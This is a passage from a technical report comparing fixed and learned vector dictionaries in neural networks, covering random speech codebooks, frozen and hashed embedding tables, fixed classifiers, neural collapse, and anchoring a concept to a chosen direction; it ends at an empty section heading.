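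These comparisons support fixing a well-chosen dictionary more than fixing a random one. On a grid, neighbouring codes share most of their coordinates, so the encoder can give similar patches similar codes, whereas a nearly orthogonal dictionary has no neighbouring codes like these.

### Random codebooks in speech recognition

BEST-RQ, a method for training speech recognisers, uses a fixed random codebook. Chiu, Qin and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Self-Supervised Learning with Random-Projection Quantizer for Speech Recognition*. The method multiplies short stretches of audio features by a fixed random matrix, finds the nearest of the codebook's 8,192 vectors, and uses that vector's number as a label. During pretraining, it hides parts of a recording and the model predicts their labels from the rest. The model then learns to transcribe speech from transcribed recordings.

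They compared this codebook with two learned ones, using each in two ways. The figures are word error rates on the harder of two standard test sets:

| Codebook | Transcribing directly from the labels | After pretraining on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.8% | 2.9% |
| Learned, simple encoder | 75.2% | 2.9% |
| Learned, transformer encoder | 36.1% | 3.1% |

The random labels preserve much less of what was said than those from the transformer encoder, but they work as well for pretraining. Predicting even a crude hidden label requires the model to learn how speech continues. With less pretraining data, the better learned codebook produced better recognisers, but this advantage disappeared as the data increased.

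In the latest work, *Enhancing BEST-RQ Pseudo-Label Quality through Online Refinement for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) improved on a single random codebook by fitting the matrix and the codebook to the audio. They pretrained on 960 hours of speech and then used 100 labelled hours. The word error rate fell from 10.1 percent, with the best of five random seeds, to 9.2 percent.

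But four random codebooks, each supplying its own labels for the network to predict, also reached 9.2 percent, and fitting those four to the raw audio gave no further improvement. Using four codebooks increased pretraining time by about 30 percent. The best result, 8.8 percent, came from adding a codebook learned from the network's own middle layers, whose features are richer than raw audio.

*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, November 2026) improved the random version without learning any codebook entries. Across five languages, the average word error rate was 10.4 percent without pretraining, 9.3 percent with one random codebook and 8.9 percent with four. Giving more weight to whichever codebook the model currently predicted worst reduced the rate to 8.4 percent. Most of the gain came from Portuguese, which had only 161 hours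 of labelled speech, and the rate barely changed for English, which had 4,000 hours.

BEST-RQ differs from a fixed dictionary inside a network in two ways. Its labels are fixed functions of the audio, so the designer chooses both each code's direction and when it fires. But the network only has to predict the labels, and its internal representation of speech can take any form that allows this. The results are good evidence that arbitrary targets can teach a network useful features, but weak evidence about the effects of forcing its activations through arbitrary directions.

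### Features at meaningful angles

The main argument for learning the directions is that the angles between them can carry information. A trained network may place related features close together, or arrange a cycle of features in a circle, as Zhong and Andreas's networks did for addition modulo 199. A nearly orthogonal dictionary cannot reproduce such an arrangement if each feature is assigned a single atom.

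If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring days have an inner product of 0.62, days two apart −0.22, and days three apart −0.90. A learned dictionary can have seven atoms with exactly these overlaps, whereas no overlap in the Kloosterman dictionary exceeds 0.043.

One reply is that a network can represent similarity through shared atoms instead. Let u and v be two nearly perpendicular atoms, and represent day j as

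xⱼ = cos(θⱼ)u + sin(θⱼ)v, where θⱼ = j · 360°/7.

The inner product of two days is then

⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + ⟨u, v⟩ sin(θᵢ + θⱼ).

The first term is the inner product on a perfect circle. The second is at most 0.043 in size, so two fixed atoms reproduce the whole arrangement almost exactly. A later layer can move from one day to the next by rotating the vector, just as it could with learned atoms. The coefficients, counting Monday as day 0, are:

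| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom u | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Atom v | 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

The reply is therefore right about what the network can represent, but this representation has two drawbacks. Most days now need two active atoms instead of one. If the bottleneck has room for only the stronger of the two, Thursday and Friday both become −0.90u, and later layers can't use this vector to distinguish them. The atoms are also harder to describe. Atom u is strongly positive on Monday, weaker on Tuesday and Sunday, and strongly negative on Thursday and Friday, so a researcher who examined it alone might not recognise that it helps encode a position on a circle. If the ParityTransformer represents cycles this way, that could contribute to its lower score on automated interpretability,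 but nobody has checked.

Shared atoms work better for groups of related features. Suppose each of ten animals has its own atom uᵢ, and all ten share an atom c for "animal". If the network represents animal i as 0.71c + 0.71uᵢ, any two animals have an inner product of about 0.5. A neuron whose input weights point along c then responds to all ten, and to any new animal for which the earlier layers activate c. This provides the main benefit of overlapping learned atoms, but each animal needs one extra active atom. It also keeps the atom for "animal" separate from the atoms for each species.

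The network needs more active atoms when features have more attributes in common. If an animal's similarity to others depends on 50 equally important attributes, such as size and furriness, the network needs about 50 active atoms to represent it fully, but a two-level ParityTransformer allows only 48 for everything in a token. Keeping ten of the 50 would preserve only a fifth of the vector's squared length. The network could instead give the animal one atom and have an MLP layer look up its attributes, but it would then have to learn the similarities separately for each animal. Whether fixed directions are a serious constraint therefore depends on how many attributes real features share, which these examples can't determine.

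Some evidence comes from training learned atoms to be closer to orthogonal. In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) started with a trained SAE with 65,536 atoms for Gemma 2 2B and trained it further with a penalty on the squared overlaps between atoms. They then froze its decoder, inserted the SAE halfway through the language model, and trained small additions to the model's attention weights around it. All information from the first half of the network had to pass through the SAE to reach the second half, with 20 active atoms per token.

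Stronger penalties made the atoms closer to orthogonal without reducing accuracy on school mathematics problems. Miller and colleagues also report that interventions on single features had fewer side effects. In one example, they replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still calculated the correct answer, 624 pages a year.

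If the angles between learned atoms were essential, reducing the overlaps should have damaged the model, but it did not. This is evidence against the geometric argument, though only from one layer and one kind of task. The penalty may also have left the most important angles unchanged. It covered a random 1,024 atoms at each step, so any given pair came up only about once in 4,100 steps, and the seven days of the week account for only 21 of the more than two billion pairs.

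These atoms began as features that an SAE had learned from the finished model, so they were not random either. Random directions would nearly minimise the average squared overlap without any penalty. Freezing a random decoder in the same place and letting the language model adapt around it would test whether the learned starting directions matter.

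## Fixed vectors for input tokens and output classes

A language model has a table of vectors at each end. The input table gives each token its starting vector, and the output table turns the last activation vector into a score for every possible next token. Researchers have tried freezing both and, unlike with the ParityTransformer, have usually compared the frozen table with a learned one in the same place.

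### What a frozen input table leaves to training

Freezing the input table fixes each vector's direction, when it activates, and what it stands for. For example, token 17 always activates vector 17 with coefficient 1, and no other token activates it. The lower bounds for random features don't apply, however, because many trainable nonlinear layers follow the table.

Training can't change how similar two tokens' fixed vectors are at the start. The first trainable matrix can separate two overlapping token vectors, just as trained reading vectors can separate two overlapping atoms. But the same matrix acts on every token, so it can't set the angles between tens of thousands of tokens individually. Nonlinear layers can if every token has a different vector, but this uses some of their weights. The original vector also stays in the residual stream until a layer writes a vector that cancels it.

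### Frozen pictures of characters

In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) drew each token as a small black-and-white image, compressed the pixels into a unit-length vector, and froze the resulting table of vectors. The models had up to 0.5 billion weights and trained on about 9 billion tokens. Models with frozen tables had nearly the same loss curves as models with learned tables.

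The main result is on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, where one model with a frozen table of token vectors scored 22.29 percent and its counterpart with a learned table scored 11.37 percent. Bochkov attributes the difference to "representational interference", in which a learned table has to encode both what a token looks like and what it means.

However, each question has four options, so guessing would give 25 percent. Neither model's answers showed any knowledge of the subjects, and a score of 11 percent probably reflects how the test counted answers more than it reflects reasoning. Other frozen models also scored far below chance. Two that used the tokenizer of the language model Mistral Nemo got between 4 and 16 percent on the 20 subjects that Bochkov lists, so freezing the table can't explain why the first model scored near 25 percent.

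In a smaller experiment in the same work, Bochkov replaced the character images with random pixels and froze those instead. The model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. Both tables were frozen and gave each token its own vector, so the arrangement of the vectors seems to have mattered. In the image table, tokens of similar length have similar vectors, and tokens with the same letters may too, which could help the network learn faster. However, this was a single comparison with a 0.2-billion-weight model.

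### Sixteen-bit codes

*Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, May 2026) removed the visual information. The vocabulary has 65,536 (2¹⁶) tokens, so 16 bits are just enough to give each token a different code. The model receives each token's number in binary, repeated 64 times to fill the 1,024 coordinates of the residual stream. A second version first scrambles the bits with a fixed, reversible rule, which changes which tokens have similar codes.

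Unlike the vectors in a nearly orthogonal dictionary, these codes overlap heavily. Two tokens whose codes each contain eight ones typically have about four of those ones in the same positions, which gives a cosine of 0.5. All the input vectors also lie in a 16-dimensional subspace, so a linear readout of the code has only 16 adjustable weights.

A case with two bits shows what this costs. Suppose "cat" is 01, "dog" is 10, "because" is 00 and "Tuesday" is 11. For any linear score, the total for "cat" and "dog" equals the total for "because" and "Tuesday", so no linear readout can respond to the two animals and ignore the other two words. Two ReLU neurons can. If s is the number of ones in the code, then

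ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1)

is 1 for both animals and 0 for the others. The network can therefore recover any grouping of tokens, but it needs an MLP layer to do what a learned table could do by moving a few vectors.

Despite this handicap, the fixed codes did as well as the learned table. Bochkov trained three 32-layer models of each kind, with about half a billion weights each:

| Input | Tokens per run | Mean perplexity |
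|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 17.1 billion | 2.44 |
| Binary codes | 17.1 billion | 2.36 |
| Scrambled binary codes | 16.3 billion | 2.39 |

The best and worst runs of each kind differed by 4.5 to 4.8 percent, more than the 3.3 percent difference between the first two rows. The results therefore show no clear harm or benefit from fixing the codes. On benchmarks, the binary codes scored higher than the learned table on HellaSwag (32.3 percent against 31.3) but lower on LAMBADA (21.2 percent against 22.4).

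### The same codes in larger models

Five months later, the learned table performed clearly better. Bochkov (2026) trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens, in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* The vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so the codes still need 16 bits, now repeated 128 times. PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge by asking which of two methods would work.

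| Input | Weights | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 1.81 billion | 57.79% | 72.69% | 47.72% |
| Binary codes | 1.71 billion | 52.40% | 70.51% | 42.75% |
| Scrambled codes | 1.71 billion | 51.44% | 71.16% | 42.29% |
| Binary codes, one extra layer | 1.78 billion | 52.85% | 70.46% | 42.85% |
| Binary codes, rescaled | 1.71 billion | 53.34% | 71.49% | 44.52% |

Each version was trained only once, but all four fixed versions scored lower on HellaSwag than the model with the learned table, by at least about nine times the test's standard error. Halfway through training, the model with the learned table had already reached 54.24 percent, higher than any fixed version scored after training on twice as much text.

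The extra layer tests whether the fixed models did worse simply because they had fewer weights. It restores about two thirds of the missing weights and helps on some tasks, but it hardly changes the scores on HellaSwag and LAMBADA. The May results also count against this explanation, because the smaller models did no worse even though removing the table cut 12.5 percent of the weights, compared with 5.6 percent in October.

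The codes' length accounts for part of the gap. A code with eight ones, repeated 128 times, has length √(8 × 128) = 32, whereas a vector in the learned table starts with a length of about 0.9. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector, so the early layers would need very large outputs to change a code's direction much. Shrinking the codes to the learned table's starting length closed about a third of the gap on LAMBADA. But the May codes were nearly as long, about 23 for eight ones, so length doesn't explain why the two studies disagree.

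The amount of training may explain more. The May models trained on very large batches and made only about 5,200 updates, while the October models made about 381,000. A learned table starts random, and a token's vector gets a useful signal only when that token appears, so a short run may leave the table with little advantage. During the second half of training in the October study, the gap between the learned table and the plain binary codes grew from 3.3 to 5.0 points on LAMBADA and from 4.8 to 5.4 on HellaSwag.

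The tokenizers also differed. Two tokenizers from Bochkov's 2025 study average about 1.7 and 2.3 characters per token in English. The May tokenizer has a similar design, so it probably produces short tokens too, which would help explain the unusually low perplexity measured with it. The October models used a conventional tokenizer, in which many tokens are whole words. A vector for "hospital" can store much more useful information than a vector for "ho", and a model given short fragments has to combine them into words in its later layers, whichever table it uses. Training the October models with the May tokenizer would show how much this difference matters.

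Fixing the codes therefore constrained the larger models in practice, even though every token still had a distinct code. The results don't show that every fixed table would do as badly. Bochkov suggests replacing the bits with frozen random numbers, either 16 per token or a full-width vector. The full-width vectors would be nearly orthogonal, with typical overlaps of about 0.02 instead of 0.5, so they would test fixed directions much better. Scrambling the bits hardly changed the scores, so how crowded the codes are seems to matter more than which tokens get similar codes.

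### Hashing the vocabulary

With a hashed input table, the designer instead fixes which inputs share a vector and trains the vectors themselves. This saves memory when there are millions of possible inputs, but the network has to tell apart inputs that share a vector. Feature hashing, described earlier, uses random signs to reduce the interference between these inputs. A deep network can also use context to distinguish them.

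In *Superbloom*, Anderson, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to predict a missing link on a Wikipedia page from the links around it, choosing from about 5.3 million pages. Two hash functions each assign every page a token, and 50 pages share each token. "Copenhagen" shares its first token with 49 other pages and its second with a different 49, so only the pair identifies it. The transformer receives the two tokens separately and has to learn which page the pair represents.

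Context helps because pages that share a token by chance rarely fit the same context. If one of Copenhagen's tokens also stands for a jazz album and a species of beetle, a nearby link to Denmark makes the city much more likely. In one set of examples, an unrelated page appeared among the top ten predictions but disappeared when the input contained more links.

Resolving collisions takes several layers. On a smaller vocabulary of 500,000 pages, with 20 pages per hash token, Anderson and colleagues measured how often the model's first guess was right:

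| | One layer | Twelve layers |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per page | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Hashed | 17.8% | 43.4% |

The table overstates how much hashing hurts accuracy, because the hashed models had at most about a sixth as many weights. When Anderson and colleagues compared models of similar size on the full vocabulary, the hashed one was right 51.1 percent of the time and the unhashed one 36.2 percent. With so many pages, the unhashed model had room for only 48 numbers per vector, while the hashed one had 768.

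HashFormers, which Xue and Aletras introduced in 2022, apply the same idea to words. Some versions compute each token's vector from its hash instead of storing a table of vectors. The most efficient version used about 99,000 parameters for its inputs, compared with 12 to 38 million in ordinary models. Its performance fell by 0.4 percent on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks.

### Hashed tables for short phrases

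In 2026, developers added hashed tables of vectors for n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) to several large language models. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion pairs, far too many for each to have its own vector. As *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) explains, a hash gives the address of a vector directly from the input tokens, so the model doesn't have to search the table.

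Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe a design called Engram. At each position, it does the following:

1. **Look up the vectors.** Eight hash functions each find a vector for the last two tokens, and eight more do the same for the last three. Each function has its own table.
2. **Join them.** Engram puts the 16 vectors end to end to form one long vector e. Two pairs that collide in one table almost never collide in all eight, so they typically share only a small part of e.
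3. **Compare with the context.** A trained matrix turns e into a vector k, and the model computes a gate between 0 and 1 from how well k matches the residual stream h.
4. **Add the result.** Engram multiplies a second trained projection of e by the gate, applies a short filter across neighbouring positions, and adds the result to the stream.

The gate is σ(⟨h̄, k̄⟩/√d), where σ is the logistic function and the bars mark vectors rescaled by RMSNorm. Ignoring learned scales, this equals σ(√d · cos θ), where θ is the angle between the vectors. With d = 2,560, a cosine of 0.1 opens the gate to 0.99 and a cosine of −0.1 closes it to 0.01. The gate can therefore block a phrase that doesn't fit the context, whether the mismatch comes from a collision or from the phrase having two meanings.

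The choice of hash function matters too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, found that collisions between pairs rise sharply when the table's size is close to a multiple of the vocabulary size. Their hash assigns a pair to slot

(current token + previous token × vocabulary size) mod table size.

With 10 tokens and 30 slots, every pair that ends in token 4 goes to slot 4, 14 or 24, but with 37 slots, those ten pairs go to ten different slots. At full scale, with a table exactly 30 times the size of the vocabulary, every pair ending in "the" would share 30 slots.

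Once a model has several hash functions and a gate, the remaining collisions may do little harm. In *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, Lin (2026) gave each of the 100,000 most frequent pairs and triples its own vector while keeping the total number of weights the same. The loss was 4.4799 without these collisions and 4.4809 with them, a difference about a tenth of the variation between runs. But the models trained on only 82 million tokens, so many of the vectors had little chance to become useful, and collisions might matter more in a longer run.

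### What hashed tables add to a language model

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, in which a trained router picks a few experts for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion weights and trained on 262 billion tokens, but Engram had fewer experts and used 5.7 billion of its weights for its tables. Engram had a slightly lower loss (1.622 against 1.634) and scored higher on MMLU (60.4 percent against 57.4) and on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks (55.9 percent against 50.9). Cheng and colleagues suggest that the tables help because the early layers no longer have to reconstruct common phrases.

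*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a less favourable result. When the team replaced experts with hashed tables and kept the total size fixed, the loss fell slightly but benchmark scores did not clearly improve. This is possibly because the team trained its test models on 300 tokens per active weight, compared with about 70 for Engram. With more training, the experts may learn the same phrases by themselves.

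The team then kept the experts and made the tables larger and larger. MATH consists of competition problems, and C-Eval tests knowledge with exam questions in Chinese:

| Table size, relative to the vocabulary | Loss | MATH | BBH | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 32.5% | 53.4% | 66.9% |
| 20 times | 1.553 | 37.4% | 57.1% | 71.8% |
| 50 times | 1.541 | 37.3% | 57.6% | 72.1% |
| 100 times | 1.534 | 37.0% | 56.0% | 73.8% |
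| 200 times | 1.526 | 35.3% | 56.2% | 74.9% |

The loss and the Chinese scores kept improving, while the mathematics and reasoning scores peaked early. Comparing loss alone would not reveal this, and the same may be true of fixed dictionaries elsewhere in a network. The finished model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 51 billion weights in its n-gram tables and 125 billion in the rest of the network.

Before training, *The COUNT* (2026) counts which tokens most often follow each phrase in a large collection of text. During training, it looks up the current phrase, adds up the output vectors of the likely next tokens, weighted by scores based on the counts, and adds the result to the input. The phrases and scores never change, so this sparse code has fixed coefficients and learned directions, the reverse of the ParityTransformer.

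### Letting a hash choose the weights

A hash can also determine which weights process a token. In *Hash Layers for Large Sparse Models* (2021), Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the trained router of a mixture-of-experts layer with a fixed table that assigns each token in the vocabulary to one expert. If the table assigns "bank" to expert 12, that expert processes "bank" in every sentence. It can still respond differently to river banks and financial banks, because attention layers have already mixed context into its input.

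With 64 experts, the hashed model reached a perplexity of about 23.2 on online conversations, compared with about 23.7 for a model with a trained router. Assigning tokens to experts at random worked nearly as well as balancing the load between experts. Assigning similar tokens to the same expert was worse, at about 24.0. This may be because similar tokens are harder for an expert to tell apart than unrelated ones.

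A fixed assignment did well here partly because training a router is difficult. A router can send too many inputs to some experts and too few to others, and its choices keep changing while the experts are specialising. Trained routers are still common, however. The large models described above, from Cheng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and the Qwen team, use hashes to look up phrases but choose experts with a trained router.

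### Fixed classifiers

At the output end, a classifier has one vector wₖ for each class and gives class k the score ⟨wₖ, h⟩, where h is the last activation vector. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), in *Fix your classifier*, froze these vectors in image classifiers. They used rows of a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are all at right angles. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the accuracies were:

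| Network | Learned classifier | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| DenseNet-169 | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| ShuffleNet | 65.9% | 65.4% |

ShuffleNet lost the most, probably because it is a small network whose classifier contained about half of its weights.

The earlier layers can adapt because they produce h. Let W be the fixed matrix whose rows are the class vectors. If there are no more classes than dimensions and the rows are linearly independent, then for any learned classifier V there is a matrix A with WA = V, namely

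A = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹V.

A trainable matrix just before the classifier could cancel the effect of A, leaving the network's scores unchanged. Image classifiers usually have a nonlinear function there instead, so the cancellation isn't exact, but training can still move each class's features towards that class's fixed vector.

The fixed classifier still needs one trainable number to scale the scores. Suppose h and the class vectors all have length 1, and h points along the correct class's vector. The correct class then scores 1 and the other 999 score 0, which gives the correct class a probability of only e/(e + 999), or 0.3 percent. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises this to 96 percent.

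### Equal angles and neural collapse

Researchers later found that ordinary training often produces a similar arrangement by itself. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described *neural collapse*, which appears when an image classifier keeps training after it has fitted all its training examples. The activation vectors of each class converge towards a single point. These points end up equally far from their common centre, in directions separated by equal angles, and the classifier's vector for each class lines up with the direction of that class's point.

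The resulting vectors form a simplex, which keeps all classes as far apart as possible. If K vectors of length 1 all have the same inner product c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. A squared length can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1), and a simplex reaches this minimum. For three classes, the minimum is −0.5, so the vectors are 120 degrees apart, like the three atoms at the beginning of the report.

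If training would turn the classifier into a simplex anyway, a designer can fix it as one from the start. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* and also reduced the number of feature dimensions to the number of classes. On the image network ResNet-18, these changes cut memory use by more than 20 percent without lowering accuracy.

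The choice of simplex doesn't matter, because a rotation or reflection can turn any simplex into any other of the same size, including one with the classes in a different order. If the earlier layers can produce the rotated features, fixing the classifier only relabels them.

Fixing the class vectors can even help when some classes have very few examples. A learned classifier tends to push the vectors of rare classes together, because training rarely pulls them towards their own examples and constantly pushes them away from other classes' examples. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* that a fixed simplex improved accuracy on such data, since its vectors can't move together.

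### Similar classes and large vocabularies

A simplex of K classes needs at least K − 1 dimensions. With fewer, some pairs of classes must be closer than others, so it matters which class gets which vector. Suppose four classes share a plane, with vectors pointing right, up, left and down. If "cat" points right and "dog" points up, the network can represent an animal that might be either with a vector halfway between them, which gives both classes higher scores than "car" and "truck". If "cat" points right and "dog" points left, their scores always add up to zero, so they can be equal only when both are zero, and then "car" or "truck" scores at least as high.

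Inside a network, training can avoid a bad pairing of features and atoms by assigning the features to different atoms, but it can't change which output vector represents "cat" because the labels fix that pairing in advance. A fixed output table therefore constrains the network more than a fixed dictionary in the middle does, even if both contain the same vectors.

This doesn't mean that similar classes should always have similar codes. Superbloom also predicts pages through their two hash tokens, so its output is a fixed code for 5.3 million classes. Anderson and colleagues tried grouping similar pages under the same token instead of assigning them at random. With 20 of the 500,000 pages per token, the results were:

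| Hash functions | Correct hash token | Correct page |
|---|---|---|
| Both random | 33.4% | 43.7% |
| One random, one grouped | 37.0% | 41.1% |
| Both grouped | 37.7% | 30.2% |

Grouping similar pages under shared tokens makes each token easier to predict, because the context suggests a kind of page. It also makes the page harder to identify, because the context can't distinguish the pages that share a token. A good output code must let the network raise the scores of related classes together and still separate them.

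A language model has tens of thousands of output classes and often has to raise the scores of many at once. After "she opened the", for example, thousands of nouns are possible. A learned output table can give nouns a shared direction, so the model can raise all their scores by moving its final hidden state h along that direction. With random unit vectors in 2,048 dimensions, it would have to add up the vectors of, say, 5,000 nouns. Each noun's score would gain 1 from its own vector and a typical error of about √(5,000/2,048), or 1.6, from the others. Words that aren't nouns would get errors of the same size, which would mostly hide the nouns' gain.

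Choosing a different h would not help much, because the limit on linear readouts of many atoms also applies here. With 49,152 tokens, a random output table captures on average about 4 percent of the squared size of any given pattern of scores. Training can fit a learned table to the patterns needed for language.

Hoffer and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried a fixed classifier in a small language model. Random orthogonal output vectors did poorly, while frozen word vectors that already reflected how words are used did much better. Bochkov left the output table trainable in the May models and in the larger ones, where it contains about 100 million weights.

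## Assigning named concepts to chosen directions

The training labels determine which vector in an output table stands for "cat", but a dictionary in the middle of a network has no such labels unless the designer adds them.

### Why directions alone don't determine meanings

In the earlier example of three atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart, a trained network might use atom 1 for French, atom 2 for German and atom 3 for Italian. Rotating the plane by 120 degrees moves each atom onto the next, so the dictionary still has the same three directions. Trainable weights on either side of the bottleneck can compensate for the rotation, giving a second network with the same outputs that uses atom 2 for French, atom 3 for German and atom 1 for Italian. Both networks have the same loss, so which one training produces depends on chance.

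A random dictionary has no exact symmetry like this, but its atoms all overlap by similarly small amounts, so moving "French" from atom 17 to atom 4,012 should hardly change the loss. In the ParityTransformer, an atom usually came to represent two unrelated concepts, one for each sign.

Labels can break the tie between the two networks by giving the first a lower loss. For every text labelled French, the loss gets an extra term 1 − ⟨x̂, u₁⟩, where x̂ is the activation vector scaled to length 1. If only the atom for French is active, this term is 0 in the first network, which uses atom 1 for French, and 1.5 in the second, which uses atom 2, because the two atoms have an inner product of −0.5.

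### An impossibility result

Without labels, training may also fail to separate the concepts from one another. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general result about this. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates tracks one underlying factor of the data, such as the size of an object in a picture. The theorem assumes that:

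- there are at least two factors, and they are statistically independent, with a joint density p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d);
- the learning method receives only the data and never the factors;
- nothing else restricts the data or the models that the method considers.

Under these assumptions, infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z, while making every coordinate of f(z) depend on every factor. The same data could therefore have come from z or from f(z). A representation that is perfectly disentangled for one is completely entangled for the other, and it is impossible to tell from the data which one generated it.

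For example, suppose that size and brightness are independent standard Gaussians. Then

a = (size + brightness)/√2 and b = (size − brightness)/√2

are also independent standard Gaussians. A method that learns a and b accounts for the pictures just as well as one that learns size and brightness, but a change in size alone now changes both coordinates. The theorem also covers other distributions, such as uniform ones. One can convert each factor to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back.

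Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. Sparse autoencoders assume such structure because they add their atoms linearly, which excludes the nonlinear mixtures the theorem allows. If independent, non-Gaussian factors mix linearly, statisticians can recover them, but only up to order and scale. So even in this favourable case, the data don't determine which atom should carry which factor. A bottleneck inside a network has nonlinear layers on both sides, so it is less protected against nonlinear mixtures.

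Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors, using six methods, each with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. The seed and settings affected the results more than the method did, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the true factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version with over 14,000 models, reaches the same conclusion. A designer who trained many networks without labels, hoping that one would separate the concepts neatly, would therefore still need labels to find it.

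### Sparse Concept Anchoring

A small number of labels can be enough to put one concept in a chosen place, at least in a very small network. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained autoencoders that compress a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. They wanted "red" to lie along the first coordinate, v = (1, 0, 0, 0). Besides reconstruction error, their method uses these components:

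1. **Normalisation.** The network scales each activation vector z to length 1, giving ẑ = z/‖z‖. All colours then lie on a sphere, and only direction matters.
2. **Separation.** For every pair of colours in a batch, the loss includes (ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰, averaged over the pairs. This is 0.37 when the cosine is 0.99 but only 0.00003 when it is 0.9, so it pushes apart only vectors that nearly coincide (or point in nearly opposite directions).
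3. **Anchor.** For each example labelled red, the loss includes 1 − ẑ · v, which is zero when the vector points exactly along v.
4. **Repulsion.** A second version of the network also pushes every colour, labelled or not, off the first coordinate by penalising ẑ₁². A further term, max(0, −ẑ · v), penalises any colour on the side opposite red.

The repulsion is strong early in training and clears the first coordinate. The anchor then takes over and pulls red into the cleared space.

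The labels are deliberately unreliable. A colour (r, g, b) gets the label "red" with probability

0.08 · [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

each time it appears. Pure red gets the label 8 percent of the time and orange (1, 0.5, 0) about 0.8 percent. On average, a training run used 83 labels for 96,064 examples, or about 0.09 percent.

The supervision is less sparse than that percentage makes it look, because the training data contain only 512 distinct colours, each shown about 188 times. By the formula, about 30 of these colours, or 6 percent, should get the label at least once. In a large text collection, where most passages appear only once, labelling 0.09 percent of the examples would cover a much smaller share of the distinct passages.

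### Removing red

Fraser and Wielopolski tested two ways of removing the concept. Suppression subtracts the part of the activation vector that points along v while the network runs, and can be switched off again. Ablation permanently sets to zero all the weights that write to or read from the first coordinate. The table shows how much each raised the mean squared error, which was 0.00 for all these colours beforehand:

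| Colour | Anchor only, suppression | Anchor only, ablation | With repulsion, suppression | With repulsion, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The network no longer reproduces red. The expected error is 0.25 if it turns red into mid-grey and 0.33 if it replaces red with a random colour. Fraser and Wielopolski call these figures theoretical bounds, but they are expected values, so the measured errors can exceed them.

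In the network without repulsion, ablation damaged cyan as much as red. Cyan is the opposite of red, and training could place it at the negative end of the same coordinate. Suppose cyan lies at (−0.98, 0.2, 0, 0). Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves (0, 0.2, 0, 0), which normalisation stretches to (0, 1, 0, 0), the position of some other colour. Suppression spared cyan because the version used in the experiments acts only on vectors with a positive component along v.

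With repulsion, ablation removed red and left cyan intact. But the second network also had five dimensions instead of four, and it probably needed the fifth. Colours vary in three ways, and the surface of a sphere in four-dimensional space has exactly three dimensions. Keeping every colour except red off the first coordinate confines those colours to the surface of an ordinary sphere, which has only two dimensions. Adding a fifth dimension to the network brings this back to three.

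Ablating a concept cleanly requires a dimension that no other concept uses, so a network with 2,048 dimensions could isolate at most 2,048 single-direction concepts. The method therefore works better for a few concepts that someone might want to remove, such as knowledge of how to make weapons, than for a complete dictionary of 32,768 atoms.

Some concepts need more than one direction. In another experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to the first two coordinates. Ablating both coordinates raised the error for the vivid colours they list by 0.16 to 0.33 and did not affect black, grey or white.

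The figures in the table come from the most selective of the best networks in each set of 60 runs. Fraser and Wielopolski measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicts its error after the intervention, with 1 meaning a perfect prediction. For suppression, the chosen network scored 0.99 and the average was 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the choice made little difference. For ablation, the chosen network scored 0.98, but the average was 0.86 and the standard deviation 0.15, so a designer who trained only one network might get a much less selective result.

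They also adjusted the weights of the loss terms by hand during training, because they found no constant weights that worked. That is manageable for a network that trains for 1,500 steps, but it would take much more compute for a language model. In a transformer, a concept could also bypass the anchored layer, as features can bypass the ParityTransformer's atoms. Fraser and Wielopolski leave transformers to future work.

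### Concept bottleneck models

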